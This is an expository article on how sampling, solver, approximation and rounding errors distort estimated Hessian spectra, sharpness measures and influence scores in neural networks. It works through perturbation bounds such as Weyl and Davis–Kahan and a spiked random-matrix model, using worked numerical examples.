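# How estimation noise affects Hessian spectra, sharpness and influence functions in neural networks

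## What do influence functions, Hessian spectra and sharpness measure?

A neural network's loss measures how wrong its outputs are on a set of examples. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's weights, the numbers that determine how an input becomes an output. The curvature of the loss describes how quickly its slope changes as the weights change. Influence functions combine this curvature with slopes to estimate how much each training example contributed to a given output. Hessian spectra show how strongly the loss curves in different directions. Sharpness measures reduce the curvature around a trained model to a single number.

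Influence functions, Hessian spectra and sharpness all depend on the Hessian, a matrix with a row and a column for every weight. A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. Researchers therefore estimate it from a sample of the data, replace it with a simpler matrix, or learn about it indirectly by multiplying it by a few chosen vectors. Part of the resulting error is estimation noise, which is random error that would change with a different sample or random seed. This noise can hide a direction in which the loss curves, or make the loss appear to curve in a direction where it doesn't.

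### The Hessian and its eigenvalues

Two weights are enough to show the ideas. Take the loss

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(5w₁² + 8w₁w₂ + 5w₂²),

which has its minimum at w₁ = w₂ = 0. The gradient is the vector of first derivatives, here (5w₁ + 4w₂, 4w₁ + 5w₂). It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and it is zero at the minimum. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives, with (5, 4) as its first row and (4, 5) as its second.

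An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. Multiplying H by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1) back, so the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. A step of length t from the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue ν raises the loss by ½νt². Increasing both weights equally therefore raises the loss nine times as much as a step of the same length that increases one and decreases the other by the same amount. If the loss depended only on the sum w₁ + w₂, the second step would leave it unchanged, and the eigenvalue for that direction would be zero. If an eigenvalue were negative, the loss would fall in that direction, so the point would not be a minimum.

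The spectrum of a Hessian is the list of its eigenvalues. In trained classifiers it usually consists of a bulk, which is a continuous mass of eigenvalues mostly near zero, and a few much larger outliers. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016) showed this pattern in networks small enough to compute the spectrum exactly. On a simple two-dimensional dataset, two eigenvalues were outliers, and enlarging the network only added eigenvalues at and around zero. In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) trained small networks to classify points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 clusters, with one class per cluster. The number of large eigenvalues equalled the number of classes.

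A short calculation explains much of this. Write f(w) for the network's output on one example and ℓ for the loss as a function of that output. Differentiating ℓ(f(w)) twice gives

ℓ″ ∇f ∇fᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²f,

where ∇f is the gradient of the output, ∇²f is its matrix of second derivatives, and the raised T turns a column of numbers into a row. The average of the first term over all examples is the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, or GGN. It is the part of the Hessian that remains when one treats the network as linear in its weights, and it has no negative eigenvalues as long as the loss is convex in the outputs. Each example adds a single direction to it. With P weights, n examples and one output, at least P − n of its eigenvalues must be zero, and if examples of the same class have similar gradients, roughly one large eigenvalue per class remains. The leftover term contains ℓ′, so it shrinks as the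 network comes to fit its examples.

Later measurements on larger image classifiers agree with this account. *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (2020) found a bulk and ten outliers for VGG11 on datasets with ten classes. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) studied the same 28-million-weight architecture and traced the outliers to the GGN, since the rest of the Hessian had none. But outliers don't prove that a network has learned anything. *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* (Granziol, Zohren and Roberts, 2020) also found them in an untrained ten-class network whose accuracy was 10%, the chance level.

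The evidence for language models is less clear. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, estimated the spectrum of OpenAI's open-weight model with 120 billion parameters and found very large negative eigenvalues. These eigenvalues suggest that the model was far from a minimum of the measured loss. But Granziol and Juarev measured the loss on 64-token stretches of a public collection of Wikipedia text, without knowing what OpenAI had trained the model on. A model can be close to a minimum of its training loss and still have steep downhill directions on different text.

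Researchers interpret the eigenvectors of the outlier eigenvalues as the few directions in weight space that matter for learning. Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* that, soon after training began, the gradient lay almost entirely in the space spanned by the top k eigenvectors, where k is the number of classes. That space changed little over long stretches of training, although individual eigenvectors within it sometimes rotated quickly.

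### Sharpness

Sharpness is any measure of how fast the loss rises around a trained model's weights. Three versions are common:

- the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which gives the curvature in the steepest direction
- the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues
- the rise in loss after a perturbation, meaning a small random change to the weights or the worst change within a fixed distance

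At an exact minimum, sharpness under small enough weight changes can be calculated from the Hessian. The worst change of length ρ raises the loss by ½ρ² times the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. A random change with variance σ² in every weight raises the loss on average by ½σ² times the Hessian's trace.

In the two-weight example the largest eigenvalue is 9 and the trace is 10, so the choice between them hardly matters, but it can matter a great deal in a large network. For example, if a model has ten outliers of size 10 and ten million bulk eigenvalues of size 0.001, the outliers contribute 100 to the trace and the bulk contributes 10,000. Two models could therefore have the same largest eigenvalue but very different traces, which is one reason studies such as *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) estimate both.

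Researchers infer from low sharpness that a model has settled in a wide basin, a region where the loss stays low, and that it will therefore do well on new data. Sagun and colleagues argued that talk of separate basins can mislead because the loss surface has so many flat directions. They showed that two solutions of different quality, one from training with small batches of data and one from training with large batches, belonged to the same connected low-loss region.

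### Deriving the influence score

An influence function estimates how a model's output would have changed if one training example had been missing, without retraining the model. Let L(w) be the average loss over n training examples, w* the weights that minimise it, and z the omitted example. The derivation has four steps and closely follows *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025).

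1. Reweight one example. Give z a small extra weight ε, and let w(ε) be the weights that minimise L(w) + ε ℓ(z, w). Setting ε = 0 gives back w*, and setting ε = −1/n removes z from the average.
2. Write the stationarity condition. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇L(w(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z, w(ε)) = 0.
3. Differentiate with respect to ε and set ε = 0. This gives H · dw/dε + g = 0, where g is the gradient of the loss on z at w*. Hence dw/dε = −H⁻¹g.
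4. Apply the chain rule. If m(w) is the output of interest and g′ is its gradient, then dm/dε = −g′ᵀH⁻¹g.

Setting ε = −1/n in the result predicts that removing z changes m by (1/n) g′ᵀH⁻¹g. The influence score is g′ᵀH⁻¹g. When m is the loss on a test question, a positive score means that removing z would raise the loss, so z helped. The sign convention differs between papers. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that Koh and Liang, who brought the method to deep learning in 2017, reported the derivative for adding weight to an example, which has the opposite sign.

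The inverse H⁻¹ makes flat directions count for more. If vᵢ are the eigenvectors of H, each with length 1, and νᵢ are their eigenvalues, the score is

g′ᵀH⁻¹g = Σᵢ (g′ · vᵢ)(g · vᵢ) / νᵢ.

In the two-weight example, the score is 2/9 when both gradients are (1, 1), which lies along the steep direction, and 2 when both are (1, −1), along the flat direction. The gradients are equally long, but the loss curves nine times less in the flat direction, so the weights shift nine times as far. Dividing by an eigenvalue of 0.001 would multiply the matching part of the gradients by a thousand, along with any error in it.

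Researchers infer that training examples with high influence scores are responsible for a behaviour. Sindlinger and colleagues list debugging, data curation and compensation for rights holders among the uses of these scores. Each use depends on the score being close to the effect one would measure by retraining.

### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that w* is a minimum, that H has an inverse, and that the change is small enough for a first-order estimate. Neural networks break all of these assumptions to some degree.

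Training usually stops before the gradient reaches zero, either to save computation or to prevent overfitting. Part of the change from retraining without an example then comes from training for longer, not from removing the example. Even a fully trained network seldom has a unique minimum. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) note in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that a network with more weights than examples has many equally good solutions, and that the starting point of training helps determine which one it reaches. An influence function describes a small shift from the present solution, whereas retraining from a fresh start may reach a different one.

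Inverting H is a problem for the same reason. H has no inverse if any eigenvalue is zero, and Sagun and colleagues found that negative eigenvalues remained after training had stopped making visible progress. Deleting one example in a million is a small reweighting, but researchers often care about groups of related examples. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, report that adding up individual scores tends to underestimate a group's true effect, although it often preserves the ranking of groups.

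The standard fix is damping, which adds a positive constant δ to every eigenvalue before inverting. With δ = 0.1, an eigenvalue of zero becomes 0.1, so its contribution to the score is multiplied by 10 instead of growing without limit. Damping the Hessian works only if δ exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue. Many implementations therefore use the GGN, which has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive δ is enough. However, Bae and colleagues show that damping is equivalent to penalising the new weights for moving away from the old ones, so the score now describes a model kept close to its current weights. Hammoudeh and Lowd add that δ is hard to choose, because there may be no correct answer to tune it against, and that the calculation can diverge when δ is too small.

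For large models, even the GGN is too big to store. K-FAC, the most widely used family of approximations, ignores curvature between layers and approximates each layer's block as a Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix from two small ones. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, the full block has 10¹² entries, while the two small matrices have two million in total. A variant, EK-FAC, also corrects the eigenvalues of this approximation.

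### Four sources of error

Errors in a curvature result can come from the data sample, the numerical solver, the simplified matrix or the training run used for comparison. They have different remedies, so it helps to distinguish them.

Sampling error arises when researchers compute the Hessian on a batch of B examples instead of all n training examples. Granziol and colleagues show that each entry then has a random error with mean zero and variance proportional to 1/B − 1/n, so the error vanishes when the batch is the whole training set. *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks* (2019) also notes that the Hessian of a fixed training set is an exact quantity, however large, and has statistical variance only when it is estimated from a batch.

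Errors that average to zero can still bias quantities calculated from the estimates. Suppose a true eigenvalue is 1 and batches give 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The estimates average to 1, but their inverses, 2 and 0.67, average to 1.33. Reusing a batch causes a different bias. According to *Debiasing Mini-Batch Quadratics for Applications in Deep Learning* (2024), finding the top eigenvectors on a batch and then measuring curvature along them on the same batch overestimates the curvature, because the procedure selects directions that happen to look steep in that batch. Larger batches reduce this bias.

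Solver error comes from numerical methods that stop early or work with limited precision. The Lanczos algorithm estimates the spectrum from a series of products of the Hessian and a vector, which software can compute without storing the matrix. This estimate can be very accurate. For a network with 15,910 weights, *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) found an area of about 0.0012 between the smoothed curves of the estimated and exact spectra, where each curve encloses an area of 1.

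That check is not guaranteed to work on models a million times larger. Granziol and Juarev ran only ten Lanczos steps on the 120-billion-parameter model, which yields at most ten estimated eigenvalues per starting vector. They also approximated each Hessian-vector product by shifting the weights slightly in both directions and comparing gradients. On Pythia-160M, a small open language model, shifts of size 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ revealed clear outliers. On the same data, a shift of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻² hid these real outliers, and the spectrum resembled that of a random matrix. Computing influence functions with an iterative solver for H⁻¹g is similarly difficult, because such solvers often take thousands of steps to perform decently, as Hong and colleagues note.

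Approximation error comes from replacing the Hessian with a simpler matrix, and more data does not remove it. Granziol and Juarev tested the assumption that layers do not interact on Qwen-0.6B, a language model with 28 layer blocks. They multiplied the Hessian by random vectors with and without the terms between blocks. Leaving those terms out gave an average relative error of 0.94 and an average cosine similarity of 0.31 between the two results, where 1 would mean identical directions. For a fine-tuned 1.3-billion-parameter coding model, the relative error was 1.21 and the cosine was close to zero. These large errors do not translate directly into errors in influence scores, because the test applied the full Hessian to random vectors, whereas an influence function inverts a damped matrix and applies it to the gradients of real examples.

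The fourth source of noise is randomness in training, which is separate from the Hessian. Two training runs on the same data differ in their initial weights and batch order, so they produce different models. Researchers who check an influence score by deleting the example and retraining therefore compare the score with a target that varies, which can make an accurate score look wrong. Hammoudeh and Lowd warn that the random seed alone can significantly change an example's measured influence.

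Even if H⁻¹g were computed exactly, influence scores would still differ from the results of retraining. Bae and colleagues divide this difference into five parts. One is solver error, the error in computing H⁻¹g. The other four come from damping, stopping training early, using a first-order estimate, and starting at the trained weights instead of from scratch.

### Three different Hessians

How much sampling error matters depends on which Hessian a researcher wants to measure. Granziol and colleagues distinguish the batch Hessian, which averages over the examples in one batch; the training-set Hessian, which averages over all n training examples; and the population Hessian, which averages over the whole distribution the examples came from.

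Influence functions require the training-set Hessian because they estimate the effect of removing an example from that set. A batch Hessian is a noisy estimate of it, and enough computation removes the noise. Claims about generalisation, meaning performance on new data, require the population Hessian instead, which computation alone cannot determine.

The training-set Hessian would be an unbiased estimate of the population Hessian if the weights were chosen without using the training data. But training chooses weights that fit those examples, which can bias the estimate substantially. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the curvature with respect to an output contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. If a network gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on training examples and 0.7 on new ones, this factor is about 0.01 on the training examples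 and 0.21 on the new ones. The training-set Hessian would then make the loss look much flatter than it is on new data.

*The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* compared training data with separate test data and reported a clear difference in the magnitude of the Hessian spectrum. Granziol and colleagues got a seemingly conflicting result when they enlarged an image dataset a hundredfold with random flips and crops. The spectrum changed only slightly, mainly through somewhat smaller extreme eigenvalues. They concluded that the training-set and population Hessians may be similar, the opposite of what an earlier paper with the same first author had found. The comparison with test data is better evidence on this question, because flipped and cropped copies still come from images that the network has fitted. Such copies can show the effect of a larger sample but not the effect of fitting.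 The shape of the spectrum is more robust than its scale, since *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* found a bulk and ten outliers on both training and test data.

Using held-out examples avoids the bias from fitting and leaves only sampling noise. But even an exact population Hessian would not determine how well a model generalises. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (2019) argues that the gap between training and test loss also depends on how much gradients vary between examples. That variation is described by a different matrix, which has to be estimated separately.

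## How far can an error in the Hessian move its eigenvalues and eigenvectors?

An estimate of the Hessian equals H + E, where H is the Hessian being estimated and E is the error. The error may come from using a small batch, replacing the Hessian with a simpler matrix, or rounding. The classical bounds hold in all these cases because they depend on E only through its norm ‖E‖, the largest factor by which E stretches any vector. If E is symmetric, this norm equals its largest eigenvalue in absolute value.

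### Eigenvalues

Let νᵢ be the i-th largest eigenvalue of H and λᵢ the i-th largest eigenvalue of H + E. Weyl's inequality states that

|λᵢ − νᵢ| ≤ ‖E‖ for every i.

The largest eigenvalue of H is the highest curvature xᵀHx over all directions x of length 1. The error E changes the curvature along x by xᵀEx, which lies between −‖E‖ and ‖E‖, so the largest eigenvalue can't change by more than ‖E‖. The proof for the other eigenvalues uses the min-max principle, which describes each of them as a maximum over subspaces. Eldridge, Belkin and Wang (2017) use the same principle in *Unperturbed* to derive tighter bounds.

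The limit is the same for all eigenvalues, so the relative error can be much larger for small ones. With ‖E‖ = 0.1, an eigenvalue of 50 is wrong by at most 0.2%, but an eigenvalue of 0.05 can be estimated anywhere between −0.05 and 0.15, so even its sign is uncertain. The outliers are therefore the most reliable part of an estimated spectrum, and the least reliable are the eigenvalues near zero, which influence functions divide by.

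A small error E shifts an eigenvalue by approximately vᵢᵀEvᵢ, the curvature of the error along the true eigenvector vᵢ. This shift averages to zero over batches if E does. The largest eigenvalue is still too high on average, because of the bias described earlier towards directions that happen to look steep in a batch. The trace has no such bias, since calculating it doesn't involve picking the steepest direction.

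### Eigenvectors and the eigengap

A small error can turn an eigenvector a long way. To see why, write the estimated eigenvector as vᵢ plus a small amount cⱼ of each other true eigenvector vⱼ, and substitute this into (H + E)v = λv. Ignoring products of two small quantities and comparing the vⱼ parts of both sides gives νⱼcⱼ + vⱼᵀEvᵢ = νᵢcⱼ, and so

cⱼ = vⱼᵀEvᵢ / (νᵢ − νⱼ).

The numerator, the coupling, measures how strongly the error mixes the two directions. The denominator is the difference between their eigenvalues, so an eigenvector mostly rotates toward others whose eigenvalues are close to its own.

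The two-weight loss introduced earlier has eigenvalues 9 and 1. An error that only couples the two eigenvectors, with strength 0.1, turns each of them by about 0.1/8 = 0.0125 radians, which is less than one degree. If the eigenvalues were 1.1 and 1, the same error would turn them by 32 degrees. The formula above would overestimate this turn because it only applies to small ones. When two eigenvalues coincide, the denominator is zero and the expansion breaks down, as *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) notes. The loss then forms a round bowl in those two directions, with no steepest direction. If the bowl is only nearly round, a small error can change which direction is steepest.

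The Davis–Kahan theorem gives a bound for errors of any size. Its original form uses distances between true and estimated eigenvalues. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that uses only the true ones:

sin θᵢ ≤ 2‖E‖ / gapᵢ.

Here θᵢ is the angle between the true and estimated eigenvectors, and gapᵢ is the eigengap, the distance from νᵢ to the nearest other eigenvalue of H. The overlap between the two eigenvectors is 1 − sin²θᵢ, so a sine of 0.1 means an overlap of 0.99.

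*Random perturbation of low rank matrices* (O'Rourke, Vu and Wang, 2013) explains where the factor of 2 comes from. If the gap is at most 2‖E‖, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the bound holds trivially because no sine exceeds 1. If the gap is larger, Weyl's inequality guarantees that the neighbouring eigenvalue moves by less than half the gap. At least half the gap therefore remains, and using half the gap in the original theorem doubles the bound.

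They also give an example in which the spectrum is exactly right but the eigenvectors are wrong. Let H have eigenvalues 1.01 and 0.99, with eigenvectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let the error E have rows (−0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.01), so that ‖E‖ is about 0.014. H + E has the same eigenvalues as H, but its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), 45 degrees away from the true ones. Finding the same spectrum on two batches therefore doesn't show that the eigenvectors agree.

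### Stable subspaces with arbitrary directions inside them

The theorem also applies to the subspace spanned by the top k eigenvectors. In the form that *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses, the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces is at most 2‖E‖ / (νₖ − νₖ₊₁), where νₖ is the kth largest eigenvalue of H. The bound doesn't depend on the gaps among the top k eigenvalues. Suppose H has eigenvalues 5, 4.9 and 1, and ‖E‖ = 0.1. The bound is then about 0.05 for the subspace spanned by the top two eigenvectors. For the top eigenvector alone it is 2, which is uninformative because a sine can't exceed 1.

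| Quantity | Eigengap | Bound on the sine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First eigenvector | 0.1 | 2 (no information) |
| Second eigenvector | 0.1 | 2 (no information) |
| Plane of the first two | 3.9 | 0.051 |
| Third eigenvector | 3.9 | 0.051 |

The plane can tilt by at most 3 degrees, but the first eigenvector can end up anywhere in it. For example, an error could lower the curvature along v₁ by 0.1 and raise it along v₂ by 0.1. The estimated eigenvalues would still be 5, 4.9 and 1, and the plane would not move, but the top eigenvector would now be v₂, which has zero overlap with the true one, v₁.

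A small gap also increases the number of examples needed to estimate an eigenvector. Suppose H is the GGN of a network with one output and squared loss, and the output gradients are Gaussian with mean zero. With a batch of B examples, the coupling between vᵢ and vⱼ is then typically about √(νᵢνⱼ/B). For the first two eigenvectors this is about 4.95/√B, which the formula for cⱼ divides by their gap of 0.1. Keeping the mixture between them below 0.1 therefore takes about 245,000 examples, compared with only about 30 for the mixture between either of them and the third eigenvector.

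If the first two eigenvalues were equal, no amount of data would be enough to identify their individual eigenvectors. Cheng, Wei and Chen (2020), in *Tackling small eigen-gaps*, point out that when all the nonzero eigenvalues of a matrix are equal, one can recover only the subspace spanned by their eigenvectors, even without noise. Any set of perpendicular unit vectors that spans this subspace is an equally valid choice of eigenvectors.

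This matters when researchers interpret a single eigenvector. Suppose that moving a classifier's weights along v₁ changes its predictions for cats, and moving them along v₂ changes its predictions for dogs. The top eigenvector might be v₁ on one batch and an equal mixture of v₁ and v₂ on another. A researcher with only the second batch would conclude that the network has a direction for pets. Moving along that vector would have a real effect, but nothing in the loss would distinguish it from the other directions in the plane spanned by v₁ and v₂.

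Comparing whole subspaces avoids this problem. In *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2019) used principal angles to compare the subspace spanned by the Hessian's leading eigenvectors with the one spanned by the leading eigenvectors of a matrix built from the gradients of individual examples. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other, and each later one is the smallest angle between vectors perpendicular to those already chosen. On datasets with ten classes, the cosines of the first ten angles were close to 1 for most of training, so the two subspaces nearly coincided, though their individual eigenvectors may not have. Clustered eigenvalues could explain why Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer saw a stable top subspace whose individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly.

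A subspace spanned by eigenvectors is stable only if a gap that is large compared with ‖E‖ separates their eigenvalues from the rest. With eigenvalues 5, 4.9, 4.8 and 1, the top three eigenvectors span a stable subspace, but the top two don't, because the third eigenvalue is only 0.1 below the second. The bulk may contain no large enough gap. A million eigenvalues spread between 0 and 0.1 are on average 10⁻⁷ apart, so the theorem gives no information about a typical eigenvector there unless ‖E‖ is below about 5 × 10⁻⁸.

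### The rounding floor

Even a Hessian computed on all the training data contains rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, each operation has a relative error of up to u = 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸. According to Netlib's *Further Details*, part of the guide to the linear algebra library LAPACK, standard routines return almost exactly the eigenvalues of H + E, where E is an error matrix whose norm is about u‖H‖ times a factor that grows modestly with the size of the matrix. By Weyl's inequality, every eigenvalue can then be wrong by about u‖H‖. If the largest eigenvalue is 100, this error is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, so a computed eigenvalue of 10⁻⁷ is indistinguishable from zero.

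Netlib's *Error Bounds for the Symmetric Eigenproblem* gives an example with eigenvalues −0.52, 0.17 and 11.34. With the size factor set to 1, the formula predicts an error of at most 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ for each. The actual errors were 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. The last is about four times the prediction, so u‖H‖ is an order-of-magnitude estimate of the floor, not a strict limit.

The rounding-error floor can be high in large models. Granziol (2025), in *HessFormer*, estimated the spectrum of a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on two datasets. The most extreme eigenvalues were about −82,000 and −72,000, and most of each spectrum lay in a single peak, at about 0.01 for one dataset and 10⁻⁶ for the other. Rounding errors grow with the largest eigenvalue in magnitude, so the floor u‖H‖ is between 0.004 and 0.005 here. The peak at 10⁻⁶ is thousands of times below this floor, and the peak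 at 0.01 is only about twice as high as it. To judge whether 10⁻⁶ should count as zero, Granziol compared it with the relative precision of 32-bit numbers, 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. That comparison makes the peak look too large to be a rounding error because it leaves out the factor ‖H‖.

Rounding can also create false outliers. The Lanczos algorithm builds a set of perpendicular vectors, but rounding gradually makes them less perpendicular. The algorithm then finds the same direction again and lists its eigenvalue more than once. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Granziol saw several of these "ghost" eigenvalues within 25 steps. Making each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones prevents ghosts, but it requires storing every vector. Granziol and Juarev later halved the memory this takes by storing the vectors in a 16-bit format. On Pythia-160M this barely changed the spectrum, apart from slightly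 broader outliers at one setting. This is good evidence that 16-bit storage is accurate enough for outliers, but weak evidence that it is accurate enough for eigenvalues near zero, where the same absolute error matters far more.

Stopping a solver early has a similar effect on eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are clustered. *Characterizing Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Through Hessian Eigenvector Displacement and Localization* (2026) used a tolerance of 10⁻³ for most of its eigenvalues and warns that eigenvectors may be unreliable when their eigenvalues are closer together than that.

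AliAhmad and Shukla (2026) applied these limits in *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, keeping an eigenvector only if its eigenvalue was clearly above the rounding floor and clearly separated from both neighbours. In 64-bit arithmetic, they set both thresholds at about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ ‖H‖, which limits the rotation of a retained eigenvector to roughly 0.01 radians. These thresholds account only for rounding error. Sampling error is usually far larger when the Hessian is estimated from a batch, so the thresholds would have to increase accordingly.

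With squared loss, the GGN is proportional to JᵀJ, where the rows of J are the output gradients of the examples. If the eigenvalues are computed from JᵀJ, rounding error hides those below about u times the largest, where u is the unit roundoff. Computing the singular values of J directly and squaring them resolves eigenvalues down to about u² times the largest.

### When the error is random

The bounds so far cover the worst error of a given size, and random errors are rarely that damaging. A symmetric P × P error matrix whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1, and are independent apart from the symmetry, has a norm of about 2√P, or 2,000 when P is a million. The coupling between two directions fixed in advance is typically only about 1, because positive and negative entries mostly cancel.

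To test how much this matters, O'Rourke and colleagues took a 400 × 400 matrix with only two nonzero singular values, 200 and 192, and added a random error of +1 or −1 to every entry. (For a symmetric matrix, the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues.) The norm of the error was about 40 and the gap between the singular values was 8, so the classical bound on the sine was 10, which gives no information. In 400 simulations, the actual sine was almost always below 0.2.

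A first-order expansion explains this result. The error couples the first direction to the second with a strength of about 1, and dividing by the gap of 8 gives roughly 0.1. The other 398 directions have a combined coupling of about √400 = 20, but their singular values are 200 away, so they also contribute about 0.1.

Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, proved a bound with the same structure. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, the error in the top subspace is at most

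‖E‖/νₖ + x/(νₖ − νₖ₊₁),

where x is the largest coupling among the leading eigenvectors. The small gap now divides x instead of the much larger ‖E‖. The bound requires a gap of at least 4‖E‖, whereas the classical theorem needs a gap of about 157‖E‖ to guarantee an error below 0.01. But the full bound has a factor of 24 in front, so it is more useful for showing how errors scale than for calculating an error bar.

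The rounding floor can also be lower than the worst case. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) treats rounding as an independent random relative error ε in each entry of the Hessian. The width of the resulting noise band is about ε times the root-mean-square eigenvalue, instead of ε times the largest. If one eigenvalue is 100 and a million others are near zero, the root mean square is 0.1 and the floor is a thousand times lower. This estimate assumes rounding errors are independent and spread evenly over the matrix, which isn't guaranteed in a real solver.

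Sampling errors in a Hessian fit the random model less well. A single example changes every entry at once, so the errors aren't independent. In a GGN, the changes are largest along directions with large gradients, which tend to be the leading eigenvectors. The coupling x can then be much larger than for independent errors. Cheng and colleagues proved that one can recover individual eigenvectors even when the gaps are about √P times smaller than the classical requirement, but their method needs the errors above and below the diagonal to be independent. An ordinary Hessian estimate is symmetric, so each error above the diagonal is repeated below it.

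Randomness in the error also does little to stop an eigenvector from mixing with the bulk. Each coupling to a bulk direction is small, but there are so many that their combined size is comparable to ‖E‖. In simulations on random graphs, Eldridge and colleagues found that the top eigenvalue moved much less than Weyl's inequality allows, while the total error in the top eigenvector was close to the Davis–Kahan bound. Tran and Vu cite a result from random matrix theory in which the top estimated eigenvector becomes completely random if the noise is strong enough relative to the true eigenvalue.

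## When does sampling noise hide a real direction or produce a false one?

The classical bounds limit how far an error can turn an eigenvector. If the error is random, one can calculate how far the eigenvector actually turns, and true eigenvalues below a sharp threshold disappear from the estimate. Granziol and Baskerville (2020), in *A Random Matrix Theory Approach to Damping in Deep Learning*, applied this theory to neural networks. They write the Hessian of a batch as H + E, where H is the population Hessian and E is a random symmetric matrix with mean zero. They assume that H has only a few nonzero eigenvalues, called spikes. When the entries of E are independent apart from the symmetry, this is called the spiked Wigner model.

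Let σ be the standard deviation of a Hessian entry across examples, and let n now be the number of examples in the batch. Averaging reduces the noise in each entry to σ/√n, and the noise level of the whole matrix is

s = σ√(P/n).

With a million weights, 100 examples and σ = 0.01, the noise level is 1. When P is large, the model makes three predictions:

- The eigenvalues of the noise fill the interval from −2s to 2s, and their density has the shape of a semicircle.
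- A true eigenvalue ν above s produces an outlier at ν + s²/ν. Its eigenvector has an overlap of 1 − s²/ν² with the true one.
- A positive true eigenvalue below s produces no outlier, and its eigenvector has no overlap with the top estimated one.

Negative eigenvalues behave in the same way with the signs reversed. The table shows some results for s = 1.

| True eigenvalue | Estimated eigenvalue | Overlap | True curvature along the estimated eigenvector |
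| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5.2 | 0.96 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1.2 | 2.03 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 2 (noise edge) | 0 | 0 |

The eigenvalue of 0.9 belongs to a hidden direction. The eigenvalue of 1.2 does produce an outlier, but its eigenvector is mostly noise.

Noise inflates every outlier from ν to ν + s²/ν. The true curvature along the estimated eigenvector, which one could measure on a fresh batch, is ν times the overlap, or ν − s²/ν. In this model, averaging the two measurements therefore recovers ν.

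The noise level falls as 1/√n, so halving the smallest detectable eigenvalue takes four times as many examples. In the table, the eigenvalue of 0.9 would cross the threshold with about 124 examples instead of 100, but reaching an overlap of 0.75 would take 494 examples.

Noise can also produce a spurious direction. Software that computes the top two eigenvectors returns two vectors whether or not two are detectable. Suppose H has eigenvalues 3 and 0.9, and s = 1. The estimated eigenvalues are 3.33 and 2, so the second looks more than half as important as the first. But the second estimated eigenvector comes from the edge of the noise spectrum and has no overlap with either true eigenvector.

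A researcher can measure the curvature along a hidden direction accurately if a candidate direction v is already available from another source. The estimate vᵀ(H + E)v has a standard error of only about s√(2/P), or 0.0014 in this example. The researcher could then measure the eigenvalue of 0.9 to within about 0.2%, using the same batch that was too noisy to find it.

### Why the threshold is half the noise edge

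The noise eigenvalues extend up to 2s, but a true eigenvalue is detectable once it exceeds s. A short derivation for a single spike, H = νvvᵀ, shows why.

1. If x is an eigenvector of H + E with eigenvalue λ, then (λ − E)x = ν(vᵀx)v.
2. Multiply both sides by the inverse of λ − E, then by vᵀ, and divide by ν(vᵀx). This gives 1/ν = vᵀ(λ − E)⁻¹v.
3. The right-hand side is an average of 1/(λ − μ) over the noise eigenvalues μ, weighted by the overlap of v with each noise eigenvector. Because v is unrelated to the noise, the weights are nearly even. For a semicircle, the average G satisfies s²G² − λG + 1 = 0.
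4. Setting G = 1/ν gives λ = ν + s²/ν.

Outside the noise interval, G is largest at the edge, where it equals 1/s. If ν is below s, then 1/ν is larger than 1/s, so the equation has no solution and no outlier appears.

The edge 2s is the highest curvature of the noise in any direction, while s is the length of the vector Ev, the combined coupling of one fixed direction v to all the others. The first-order formula for the rotation of an eigenvector divides this coupling by the gap ν. This gives a sine of s/ν for the rotation angle, which agrees with the overlap in the model.

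Papers on neural networks sometimes confuse the threshold for detecting a true eigenvalue, s, with the edge of the noise, 2s. Granziol (2020), in *Curvature is Key*, puts the threshold at 2s in one lemma, although the theorem just before it has s. The lemma can't be right, because a true eigenvalue just above 2s would appear at 2.5s and one just below it at 2s. A threshold of s produces no such jump. Granziol and Baskerville state the correct threshold, but their proof places the edge of the noise "roughly" at s. About 20% of the noise eigenvalues lie above s, so a researcher who took s as the edge would mistake them for outliers.

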